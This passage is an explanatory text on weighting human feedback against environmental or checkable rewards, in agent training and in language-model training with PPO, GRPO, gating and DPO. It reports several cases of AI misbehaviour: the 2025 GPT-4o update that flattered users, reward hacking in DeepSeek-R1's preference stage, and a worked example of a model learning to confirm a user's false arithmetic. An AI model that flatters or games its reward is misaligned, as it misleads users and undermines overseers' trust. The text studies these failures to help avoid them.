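Faster fading shortens the effect of the mistake but also removes good advice sooner. With a decay factor of 0.9 per episode, action biasing recovers from the mistake after 8 episodes. In the corridor with 100 cells, value takes 100 episodes to reach the first cell, and the advice has to last until then. Action biasing has an advantage here, because even a tiny β breaks a tie between two actions the agent knows nothing about. With a neural network, estimates rarely tie, so β has to stay large enough to outweigh their random differences.

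*MIRA* (2026) applies the same idea to policy improvement. It adds guidance, partly from a language model, to the advantage in PPO, then lets the guidance fade so the agent can unlearn bad advice.

### When the trainer comes and goes

A fixed schedule for lowering β suits a trainer who finishes before the agent starts learning from R. If she arrives at episode 200, β has already fallen below 2% of its initial value, so she has almost no influence. Knox and Stone (2012) therefore introduced an "eligibility module", which raises β in situations where she has recently been teaching and lowers it when she stops.

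The module describes each situation by a list of features f, with values between 0 and 1. For every feature it keeps a trace e, which records how recently the trainer was teaching while that feature was active. The weight is

β = c (e · f) / ‖f‖₁

where ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the features and c is the highest value β can reach. While she is teaching, each trace grows:

eᵢ ← min(1, eᵢ + a fᵢ)

with a = 0.2 in the experiments. When she isn't, every trace shrinks by a constant factor at each step.

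Suppose each cell in the corridor has one feature, which is 1 when the agent is in that cell and 0 otherwise. After three steps of teaching in B, the trace for B is 0.6, so β is 0.6c there. β is still 0 in A, where she hasn't taught, so the agent follows its own values there. Two more steps of teaching in B raise β to c. If the traces shrink by 1% per step after she leaves, her influence halves about every 69 steps. In a larger task, features overlap, so teaching in one state also raises β in similar states.

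The gradual rise is a compromise. The agent should respond quickly so the trainer can see she is having an effect, but if Ĥ took over at once, she would never see what the agent had already learned and couldn't comment on it. The traces record only that she was teaching, not whether she was right, so a trainer who wrongly prefers Left in C can keep her full influence there for as long as she stays, and the mistake no longer ends after 37 episodes.

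Knox and Stone tested the module with action biasing and control sharing. One of them did all the training, which took about 8 minutes per run on Mountain Car and 15 on cart pole. Each condition had only three runs, too few for statistical significance, but all of them did better than SARSA(λ) alone. Even in the least clear case, the agent earned almost twice as much reward.

Training from the start gave the best results over a whole run. If the trainer arrives late, the agent should probably keep what it has learned rather than start again with her. Over the same number of episodes, counted from when training began, agents that had already learned from R for 20 or 25 episodes did better than those that started fresh in three of four comparisons and about equally well in the fourth, even though they received four fewer episodes of training.

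### Judging the trainer by the agent's results

Neither the schedule nor the eligibility module considers whether the advice is any good. Sridharan's rule tries to. The agent keeps a list of the N policies that have performed best on the task, where policy i has a performance score pᵢ. It also builds a policy from the trainer's feedback, and measures how often this policy chooses the same action as policy i. Call this agreement mᵢ. The weight on the human signal is then

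w = Σᵢ pᵢmᵢ / Σᵢ pᵢ

Suppose the agent's two best Tetris policies clear 100 and 50 lines, and the trainer's policy agrees with them on 90% and 60% of moves. The weight is (90 + 30)/150 = 0.8. A second formula updates the weight after each game k:

wₖ = (pₖ₋₁wₖ₋₁ + pₖmₖ) / (pₖ₋₁ + pₖ)

If the last game cleared 100 lines and the next clears 300 with only 40% agreement, the weight falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

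Sridharan tested this with four people who knew little about the games or the algorithms. In Tetris, they gave feedback about twice per game. The agent cleared significantly more lines than the same learner without feedback, and more than one that reduced the weight of human feedback after every game. The other task was Keepaway, a simulated football game in which three players try to keep the ball away from two opponents. Although the participants deliberately gave wrong feedback about one time in ten, the team kept the ball longer than with SARSA(λ) alone. It did best when the agent also used the distribution of human reaction times to work out which steps the feedback referred to.

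One wrong press in ten is a mild test, though, and a trainer who is always wrong about the same thing would be harder to deal with. The rule also works poorly at the start of a task like the corridor. If performance is the reward earned, every policy scores 0 until the agent first reaches the goal, and the formula divides 0 by 0, so the designer has to choose a weight by hand when advice could help most. Later, a trainer who knows something the agent hasn't discovered will disagree with its best policies, and the rule will give her advice less weight.

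Recent methods use related tests. *M3HF* (2025) turns human feedback on teams of agents into new reward functions, checks whether each one improves performance under the original reward, and adjusts its weight accordingly. *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026) consults a pretrained robot model less often as the agent's reward improves, and stops permanently once the reward has risen steadily past a threshold. An agent that is stuck keeps its guidance, which helps if the guidance is good. But if bad advice is why the agent is stuck, as in C, this rule keeps the bad advice, whereas a fixed schedule would eventually remove it.

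*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) even allows the weight to become negative. The agent learns a reward function from several experts' comparisons of pairs of behaviours, and learns a trust weight for each expert at the same time. Experts who agree with the learned reward tend to gain trust. An expert who consistently disagrees can end up with negative trust, and the agent then learns the opposite of what that expert says. This makes sense for someone who is deliberately misleading, because reversing answers that are always wrong gives the right ones. The mathematical argument covers only the average direction of the trust updates while the reward stays fixed, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent will judge every expert correctly.

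### When the reward is wrong

Any rule that evaluates a trainer by R or fades out her influence relies on R being right. In the corridor with the forgotten vase, the route through C is worth 0.9 more than the detour. If the trainer prefers the detour by 1 and β starts at 2, action biasing keeps the vase safe for 40 episodes. Then β drops below 0.9, and the agent starts walking through C and breaking the vase.

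This is the same arithmetic that corrected for the mistaken trainer after 37 episodes. The eligibility module has the same effect once the trainer has been gone for a while. Sridharan's rule may reduce her influence while she is still present, since she disagrees with the policies that score best by R. None of these rules distinguishes a mistaken trainer from one who has noticed something missing from R, because the agent sees only that each disagrees with the reward.

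In some tasks, the weight on the person's feedback should perhaps rise over time. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles, using the brain's response to seeing an error as feedback. The environmental reward covered only success and collisions, although people also prefer a robot to keep some distance from objects. A classifier used the brain signals to estimate the probability that the person had noticed an error, and the agent received a higher reward when that probability was low.

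Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts, compared with 0% with the environmental reward alone and 54% with a detailed reward that the researchers designed. The highest weight they tried, 0.7, worked best at this stage, and Kim and colleagues suggest increasing the weight during training. However, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) got its best results with a weight of 0.3. At 0.4 or more, the agent improved early but later stalled or got worse, and its movements became overly cautious. This caution would be a fault if only success counts, but it could be an advantage around people or fragile objects.

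Neither result settles how a live trainer's influence should change. Kim and colleagues replayed recordings from 12 people who had watched a real robot, so nobody was reacting to the simulated arm as it learned.

A designer who expects both kinds of disagreement could give the trainer two channels with separate weights. The trainer's advice about which way to go would bias the choice of action and fade over time, while her objections to damage would change the reward permanently. In the corridor, a permanent penalty of 1 for entering C would keep the agent on the detour long after her advice about directions had faded. The trainer would have to use the right channel each time, which Sophie's players only partly managed with their separate button for encouragement.

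## How do language models combine human judgement with checkable rewards?

Developers also train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on two kinds of evaluation. People judge some answers by saying which they prefer, and programs check others, for example by comparing a number with the known solution. Combining the two raises the same questions about weights and timing as in the corridor example, but here the agent's actions are pieces of text.

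### Text as a sequence of decisions

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text generated so far. An action is the choice of the next token, and the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible token. Transitions are deterministic because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. The episode ends when the model stops generating or reaches a length limit, and the whole reward usually arrives with the last token.

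This reward is as sparse as the 10 points in the corridor, but developers often set γ to 1, so a long correct answer earns as much as a short one. Because the text only gets longer, the model can never return to an earlier state. It also gets only one score per answer, so it can't collect the same praise repeatedly, as the agent did between B and C. However, it can still learn to write answers that score higher than they should.

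### Two ways to score an answer

A reward model is a form of Ĥ. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt x, and developers fit a function Ĥ(x,y) that scores an answer y. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, give the usual loss for an answer y₁ that people preferred to y₂:

−log σ(Ĥ(x,y₁) − Ĥ(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula from Pref-GUIDE in another form. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the formula gives that preference an 88% probability, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Unlike TAMER's model, this one scores whole answers rather than single actions, and developers typically train it once, before reinforcement learning starts.

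With a checkable reward, R is 1 if the final answer matches the solution or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Researchers call training on such rewards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and training on a reward model reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Checks also make mistakes. Tao and colleagues tested several on 750 answers to mathematics problems that are hard to mark automatically. A strict program accepted almost no wrong answers but recognised only 10% of the correct ones. A better program recognised 68% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A reward model for mathematics recognised 92% of the correct answers at its most lenient setting but also accepted 46% of the wrong ones.

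Some methods drop the checker and reward the probability that the model gives to the known solution. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), one such score ranked correct answers above wrong ones about 90% of the time on general questions, compared with 61% for a rule-based checker. The paper also separates an AI judge's errors from errors in the judge's instructions. If the instructions leave out something that matters, as R left out the vase, a more accurate judge won't correct the omission.

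### Where each term enters

With both scores, the training objective is to maximise

E[ R(x,y) + βĤ(x,y) ] − κ KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the model before this training, and the last term penalizes drifting away from it. The divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the answers the current model writes. The penalty matters because a reward model is most reliable on text like the answers that people compared. A policy that drifts far from such text can produce answers that the reward model scores too highly.

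PPO, the actor-critic method from the comparison of teachers, treats the penalty as a reward. Each token costs κ log(π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)), and the last token also earns R + βĤ. If the model now chooses a token with probability 0.8 and originally gave it 0.2, that token costs 1.39κ. The critic learns to predict the total, so the check, the human score and the penalty all enter policy evaluation. Improvement then uses only the advantage A, by maximising

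min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where ρ is a token's new probability divided by its old one. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a good token by more than 20% in one round brings no further gain.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

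Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If 4 of 16 answers pass the check, those 4 each get an advantage of +1.68 and the others each get −0.56. The group mean serves as the baseline that a critic would otherwise provide for that prompt. The algorithm then discards it, much as REINFORCE discards its returns. R and βĤ still enter policy evaluation, but the drift penalty enters policy improvement because it is applied directly in the policy's loss.

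This difference can affect answer length. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model of the same name, points out that PPO adds up the penalty over all tokens, which may discourage long answers. DeepSeek used GRPO and replaced π₀ with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty limited only the drift since the last replacement. GRPO also doesn't need a critic, a second model about as large as the one being trained. With its usual setting, PPO did much worse than GRPO in a test on mathematics problems, but it came close after careful tuning.

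### A correction that nobody likes

Suppose a user writes that 17 × 6 is 112 and asks for confirmation. An answer that corrects the user and gives 102 passes the check, but people dislike it, so it scores (1, 0) for correctness and human approval. An answer that congratulates the user is wrong, but people like it, so it scores (0, 1).

With a weighted sum, the correction earns 1 and the congratulation earns β. A human weight above 1 therefore teaches the wrong answer. The drift penalty softens this without changing its direction. For a fixed π₀, the best policy has probabilities proportional to

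π₀(y|x) exp(reward/κ)

Suppose the original model corrects the user 95% of the time, and β is 2. After training, it corrects the user 87% of the time with κ = 1 and 26% of the time with κ = 0.25.

GRPO makes the threshold at β = 1 very sharp. If the group consists of these two answers, their advantages are +0.71 and −0.71 at any β below 1, and they swap at any β above 1. The congratulation is therefore reinforced as strongly at β = 1.01 as at β = 10.

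The conflict is less serious if the model also finds an answer that is both correct and liked, such as a polite correction. This answer receives a reward of 1 + β, which for any positive β is more than a correct answer that users dislike or a wrong answer that they like. A large weight on human feedback is therefore most dangerous when users want to hear something false, because no correct answer will please them.

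### Thumbs up in ChatGPT

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains models on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the result. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

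OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, involving user ratings, memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. User ratings had probably amplified the shift towards flattery because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Changes that look harmless can combine in this way. Suppose the main signal favours an honest answer by 1 point, and two changes each favour a flattering one by 0.6. The honest answer still scores 0.4 points higher with either change alone, but the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher with both, even though nobody has lowered the weight of the main signal. OpenAI has not published its actual weights or said what the main signal measured, so human feedback may not have outweighed a checkable reward in the real case.

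OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem, partly because none of them measured flattery. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But such trials rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they were unlikely to reveal that users were approving of flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

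### Putting the scores on the same scale

A β of 1 does not give the two scores equal influence if their ranges differ. A check gives 0 or 1, while two answers may differ by 10 points on a reward model's scale. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each reward separately within the group before adding them.

Normalising each reward separately also preserves information that GRPO loses by normalising their total. Suppose one of two answers fails on both rewards. If the other succeeds on one of them, the totals are 0 and 1, and if it succeeds on both, they are 0 and 2. GRPO gives the better answer an advantage of 0.71 in both cases. With separate normalisation, its advantage is 0.71 for one success and 1.41 for two.

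In five runs with a small model that learned to use software tools, average accuracy was 32.8% with separate normalisation and 30.2% with GRPO. The share of answers in the correct format was 81% with separate normalisation and 76% with GRPO. When the only change was to leave out the division by the standard deviation, the model never learned the format.

However, normalising the rewards separately doesn't determine which one should take priority when they conflict. In the multiplication example, the correction gets 0.71 from the check and −0.71β from the human score, so the wrong answer still scores higher when β exceeds 1.

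### Counting the human score only after the check

A gate puts correctness first by counting the human score only if the answer passes the check. The congratulation fails the check and earns 0, while the correction passes and earns 1, however large β is. A polite correction earns 1 + β, so the human score still determines which correct answer earns more.

This guarantee holds only if the human score can't be negative. A raw reward model can give any number, and comparisons don't determine its zero point. If β is 1 and the correction scores −3, its total is −2, which is lower than the 0 a wrong answer gets. The designer has to rescale the scores first, for example to between 0 and 1.

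Liu and colleagues tested a gate, with answer length in place of human preference. Their model earned one reward for a correct mathematical answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn, and lowering its weight from 1 to 0.5 made little difference to how often the model exceeded the limit. They then paid it only for correct answers. On a hard competition, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the results with separate normalisation were:

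| Length reward | Correct answers | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| For every short answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Only for short, correct answers | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the gate, accuracy rose slightly instead of falling slightly, but more answers exceeded the limit. The results might differ with human scores, because they are noisier than a token count and harder to satisfy.

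A gate has two weaknesses of its own. If the check wrongly rejects a correct answer, that answer loses its human score too. If every answer in a group fails the check, they all earn 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

Tao and colleagues avoid the second problem by letting the reward model grade answers within narrow bands. With a half-width of 0.05, wrong answers score between −0.05 and 0.05, and correct ones between 0.95 and 1.05. As long as the bands don't overlap, a wrong answer can't score higher than a correct one, and the scores still separate better answers from worse ones when the whole group is wrong.

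On four standard mathematics tests, a model trained this way averaged 62.0%, compared with 58.3% for the check alone and 56.4% for the reward model alone. On two tests whose answers are harder to check, the averages were 66.3%, 57.1% and 54.6%, in the same order. Grading the wrong answers contributed more than grading the correct ones, and a plain blend of the two scores tended to make training unstable. The reward model rated mathematical solutions, so these experiments don't show how bands would work with a score for what users like.

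*Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses a softer gate, in which a wrong answer keeps a fraction η of its credit for intermediate steps. If such a gate were applied to the human score in the multiplication example, the congratulation would receive ηβ. With η = 0.2, it would receive the highest reward only if β were above 5.

| Design | Correction (1, 0) | Congratulation (0, 1) | When the wrong answer wins |
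|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 1 | β | β above 1 |
| Separate normalisation, then a weighted sum | 0.71(1 − β) | −0.71(1 − β) | β above 1 |
| Gate | 1 | 0 | Never |
| Soft gate | 1 | ηβ | β above 1/η |
| Bands of half-width w | At least 1 − w | At most w | Never, if w is below 0.5 |

The paper chooses its weights so that a correct answer in a valid format always earns more than a wrong one. It warns that this ordering holds for total rewards but guarantees nothing about the advantages after normalisation. In GRPO, for example, two wrong answers that earn −0.05 and 0.05 get advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, the same as a wrong answer paired with a correct one. So when every answer fails, the reward model alone determines the update, and small differences in its scores have as much effect as large ones.

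*VeriGate* (2026) applies a gate to a reward model that scores individual reasoning steps. Performance dropped significantly without the gate, but removing the gate also removed the check entirely, so the result is better evidence for keeping the check than for using it as a gate rather than adding it to the score.

### Separate prompts and late preferences

Many prompts, such as a request for a poem, have no checkable answer. Developers can use a reward model to score responses to these prompts and a check for the others, so no response gets two conflicting scores.

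DeepSeek combined human judgement with checkable rewards when it trained R1. Its first experimental version learned only from rules that checked answers and their format, because DeepSeek had found that models trained at large scale learn to exploit flaws in neural reward models. This version reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. For the next version, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language. In tests on a smaller model, this reward slightly reduced coding performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people find the resulting text easier to read.

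In a later stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek combined rules for reasoning prompts with reward models for general ones. It wrote the total reward as a sum, but each kind of prompt has its own main reward. The stage lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 because it found that more steps with them might lead to reward hacking, in which the score rises without the answers getting better. In one run with the helpfulness reward model, the reward went up while the model's results on Codeforces, a programming competition site, went down. All prompts train the same network, so a flawed preference score can damage even abilities whose results can be checked.

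DeepSeek introduces preference rewards late in training, whereas schedules that fade out a trainer's advice use it most at the start. Waiting makes sense for a preference reward because it is part of the objective, and its flaws matter more the longer the model optimises it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) adds that preference rewards are feasible at this point only because the earlier stages have made the model's reasoning solid.

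The helpfulness preferences came from another of DeepSeek's models, DeepSeek-V3, rather than directly from people. The model compared each pair of answers four times in random order, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. The reward hacking may therefore partly reflect DeepSeek-V3's biases.

Developers have also kept the two kinds of reward separate in more recent work. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), on a model for images and text, describes strict correctness rewards for tasks with a known answer and rewards from a pairwise preference model for open-ended tasks. An open-ended answer that contains an invented reference or link gets a reward of zero, whatever its preference score.

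Some developers train a separate model for each domain and then combine the models, either by merging their weights or by training one model to imitate the others. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports that the developers of GLM-4.5 and MiMo-V2-Flash took this approach, whereas DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 learned different domains in the same run.

The human signal can also come from examples instead of preferences. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trains on a checkable reward together with a signal learned from human-written answers. It reports accuracy similar to training on the checkable reward alone, and answers closer to the way people write.

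### A controlled comparison

These developers changed many things at once, so their reports can't show which way of mixing works best. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) kept the algorithm fixed and changed only the prompts and the reward. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model using PPO, without a drift penalty. Each stage used 5,000 prompts, with mixed runs split evenly between mathematics and chat. An AI judge scored the two conversation tests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. All results are percentages.

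| Training | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics with a check | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with the reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat with the reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Both, each with its own reward | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Both, with the reward model only | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
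| Check first, then chat | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat first, then check | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

The model learned almost as much mathematics from preferences about chat as from checked answers, but training on checked answers improved conversation much less than training on chat preferences did. A second AI judge gave lower scores but rated the same models as better at conversation. A model with 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

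Among the mixtures, training with the checkable reward first gave the best mathematics scores, which fits DeepSeek's decision to add preferences late. But the two-stage models had twice as much training as the others, and the 2.2-point lead over the mixed run on MATH500 is a difference of 11 problems. Training on preferences did not visibly lower mathematics scores in these runs, which were much smaller than DeepSeek's.

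On the same mathematics prompts, training with the reward model worked nearly as well as training with the check. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may capture part of what makes an answer correct. If so, wrong answers with high scores are fairly rare in mathematics, and the weights matter less than the multiplication example implies. However, no answer received both scores in any of the runs, so the comparison doesn't show which design works best when the check and the human score disagree.

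## Does human feedback extend reinforcement learning or replace part of it?

Yin and colleagues could switch from a check by a program to a reward model without changing the learning algorithm. Other methods that use human feedback change the algorithm itself. A simple way to distinguish the two kinds of method is to remove the person and see whether the agent can still learn the task.

### What stays the same

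The trainer's key presses do not change the corridor's cells, the available moves or where each move leads. An agent that adds βH to its reward, or βĤ to its action values, still estimates values with a Bellman equation and shifts its policy towards actions with higher estimates. At β = 0, reward shaping, Q augmentation, action biasing and control sharing all reduce to the original SARSA or Q-learning agent. Advise has no β, but at p = 0.5 its labels carry no information, so the agent follows its own policy.

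Human feedback extends reinforcement learning if β fades to 0 during learning, because the convergence results for tabular agents then apply and R alone determines the agent's final objective.

The weight given to human feedback doesn't by itself determine whether the feedback extends reinforcement learning or replaces part of it. A designer could combine environmental reward R and human feedback H as (1 − β)R + βH, which gives ordinary reinforcement learning at β = 0 and contains no environmental reward at β = 1. It helps to consider the objective, the evaluation and the improvement separately.

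If β stays above 0 and H depends only on the state and action, R + βH is another reward function. The corridor is then a different MDP, and all the usual theorems apply to it. But its best policy may also be different, as when the trainer's presses sent the agent round the vase. Adding βH therefore extends the original algorithm but changes the objective, which is a fault only if the trainer meant her presses as guidance.

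### When the person supplies the whole objective

Many methods start without a reward function. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual setting as an MDP without a reward function, in which a person compares stretches of behaviour. In each round, the algorithm picks recorded runs for the person to compare and refits a reward model to the answers. It then collects new runs and updates the actor and the critic, using the reward model's output as the reward. This second half of the round is ordinary actor-critic learning, and almost any other standard reinforcement learning algorithm could be used instead.

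The reward changes as the model learns from more comparisons. Suppose the model first gives 0.2 for Right in B and later gives 0.6. The values the agent learned from the 0.2 are now out of date, although neither the corridor nor the policy has changed. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that agents that learn from stored experience can address this by relabeling the old steps with the latest model's rewards.

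*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) gives a theoretical reason why standard reinforcement learning algorithms still work with human feedback. If a person's comparisons come from a hidden reward function, with some noise, then learning from them reduces to learning from rewards and is at most slightly harder.

Some preferences don't fit any reward function. Suppose a person prefers run 1 to run 2 because it is faster, run 2 to run 3 because it is safer, and run 3 to run 1 because it is smoother. A reward function would need r₁ > r₂ > r₃ > r₁, which is impossible. Theorists then look for a "von Neumann winner", a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons on average against any other policy. Here, that policy picks each run a third of the time. In this case, the person's feedback replaces both the reward function R and the goal of maximizing expected return, so the Bellman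 optimality equation no longer describes the optimal policy.

### Evaluation without look-ahead

TAMER also removes R, but Knox and Stone write that H is "not an exact replacement" for a reward function. Taking the action with the highest value of H is already a policy, so they regard running a reinforcement learning algorithm on H as unnecessary computation.

TAMER still fits the template in a technical sense. With H as the reward and γ = 0, the Bellman equation becomes

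Q(s,a) = H(s,a)

and the Q-learning update turns into TAMER's regression. Knox and Stone note that many reinforcement learning algorithms are easy to convert in this way. But the equation no longer connects one cell to the next. The transition probabilities have dropped out of it, and so has the agent's policy. In generalized policy iteration, the agent has to evaluate again whenever its policy changes, whereas TAMER's Ĥ stays valid, provided that the trainer judges actions by a fixed standard. She has done the long-run evaluation in her head.

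In COACH, too, the trainer evaluates the policy, but her judgements have to change as the policy does. COACH is therefore still a form of generalized policy iteration, with the algorithm doing the policy improvement.

Without a trainer, neither agent learns anything. It can walk into G a hundred times, but the 10 points never enter its updates.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, went further and removed the trial and error. Their method, DPO, starts from the objective for language models in the previous section, but without the checkable reward:

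E[Ĥ(x,y)] − κ KL(π, π₀)

The previous section's formula for the best policy, written out in full, is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(Ĥ(x,y)/κ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities of all answers to x add up to 1. This formula is hard to use directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible text. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

Ĥ(x,y) = κ log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + κ log Z(x)

Every policy therefore corresponds to a reward model for which it is the best policy. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The term with Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Putting the rest into the usual loss for a reward model, with y₁ as the preferred answer, gives

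−log σ( κ log[π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)] − κ log[π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x)] )

The only unknown is now the policy. Developers minimise this loss over a fixed set of comparisons, as in ordinary supervised learning. They need no separate reward model or critic, and the language model doesn't write any new answers during training. (Rafailov and colleagues write β for κ, but it has nothing to do with the human weight.)

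Suppose the model can either correct or congratulate the user who writes that 17 × 6 is 112. The original model corrects the user 95% of the time, and people prefer the congratulation in 88% of comparisons. With κ = 1, the average loss is lowest when the difference inside σ is 2 in favour of the congratulation, because σ(2) is 0.88. The odds of a congratulation then rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, from 1:19 to 7.4:19, so the model congratulates the user 28% of the time. A reward model fitted to the same comparisons would score the congratulation 2 points higher, and the best policy under that reward model would also congratulate the user 28% of the time.

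A reward model's zero point is undetermined, but this does no harm in DPO. Rafailov and colleagues show that shifting the reward by any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy.

The gradient of the loss retains part of policy improvement. Each comparison makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely, much as a button press does in COACH. The size of the update depends on how badly the current policy ranks the pair. Its weight is 0.5 at the start and 0.12 once the difference is 2 in favor of the preferred answer. In the experiments, leaving out this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

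DPO does not evaluate the current policy. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that it still limits drift through π₀. Unlike a permanent βH, which changes the objective but not the algorithm, DPO therefore keeps the objective of preference training and replaces the algorithm.

With models of up to 6 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, DPO was better than PPO at controlling the sentiment of generated text, and at least as good at summaries and single replies in a dialogue. The method suits text unusually well. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that developers can treat a whole answer as one action, so there is no later state to evaluate. Unlike a robot arm, the model also doesn't have to explore to find out where its actions lead.

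### People write R as well

According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the main difference between standard reinforcement learning and reinforcement learning from human feedback is who sets the objective and when. In the standard approach, a designer specifies it in advance. With human feedback, a person defines it and keeps refining it while the agent learns. Their survey covers only methods in which human feedback is the sole source of truth about the objective. This excludes reward shaping and other ways of helping an agent with a task that is already specified, so it leaves out most of the methods that Knox and Stone compared.

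On this view, R and H can't conflict, because there is no separate R. If the trainer presses −1 whenever the agent enters C, then staying out of C is part of the task, and nobody has to foresee the vase. But nothing else can correct the trainer when she is wrong. Kaufmann and colleagues mention concerns that an agent may learn to exploit errors in people's judgement, or to influence its teacher to give feedback that is easier to satisfy.

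Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, argues that people are part of all reinforcement learning. They choose the problem, define the states and actions, write the reward function and decide when to use the agent. He divides a project into five phases, from identifying the problem to maintaining the finished system, and treats live advice to the agent as an optional addition to the learning phase. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, make the same case with four phases that can repeat. After testing an agent, experts in the task may decide to deploy it, train it further or redefine the problem. Taylor is a co-author of this second paper, so it isn't independent support.

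R and H then both come from people, who gave them to the agent at different times, and neither is automatically right. If they conflict, the designer has a reason to look at the MDP again. Taylor's examples include the bicycle that rode in circles and a boat that got stuck in a loop of rewards instead of finishing its task. If the designer asks the trainer why she keeps pressing −1 in C, he can add a penalty for broken vases to R, and the agent no longer needs her presses. Until he does, the agent has no rule for resolving the conflict, and Taylor lists how to combine conflicting advice as an open question.

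The reward function (R) and human feedback (H) both come from people, but they are different kinds of signal. R stays fixed once someone has written it, whereas an algorithm that learns from H has to cope with a trainer whose responses vary.

### Feedback as evidence about a hidden reward

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the person a player in the task. Researchers now usually call their model an assistance game. It is the tuple

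⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

where Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions of the human and the robot. The reward R depends on a parameter θ from the set Θ. Only the human knows θ, but both players know how likely each starting state and each θ is, which is P₀. Both receive the same reward, so the robot does best by finding out what the human wants.

In this model, a press is just one of the human's actions. It adds no reward but gives the robot evidence about θ. Suppose θ represents whether the vase in C matters. If it does, entering C reduces the reward by 5, so the route through C is worth 4 from B instead of 9. The detour is worth 8.1 either way. The robot starts with a probability of 0.1 that the vase matters, so it values the route through C at 8.5 and sets off. The trainer then presses −1, which she does 80% of the time if the vase matters and 10% of the time, by mistake, if it doesn't. By Bayes'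 rule, the odds that it matters rise from 1:9 to 8:9, a probability of 0.47. This lowers the value of the route through C to 6.6, so the robot takes the detour.

If she presses the key a hundred more times, the robot becomes certain that the vase matters, but the value of the route never falls below 4. With R + βH, each press would lower the value further. Praise can't lead the robot into a loop either, because the robot gets no reward from the praise itself.

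Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies reduces to a standard problem for a single agent that can't see the full state. The robot needs to remember only the visible state and its belief about θ. The Bellman equation still holds once the belief is part of the state. This extends the MDP, and changes it more than adding H to a reward does.

It also changes what the person should do. In an example from the paper, a human and a robot make paperclips, worth θ each, and staples, worth 1 − θ each. The human first makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.51, the human working alone would make two paperclips. The robot would then conclude that θ is above 0.5 and make 90 paperclips, for a total value of 46.9. If the human instead makes one of each, and the robot takes this to mean that she values both nearly equally,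 the total is 51. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains about 4 on the robot's. A good teacher therefore doesn't just act as she would alone, and a robot that assumes she does will misread her.

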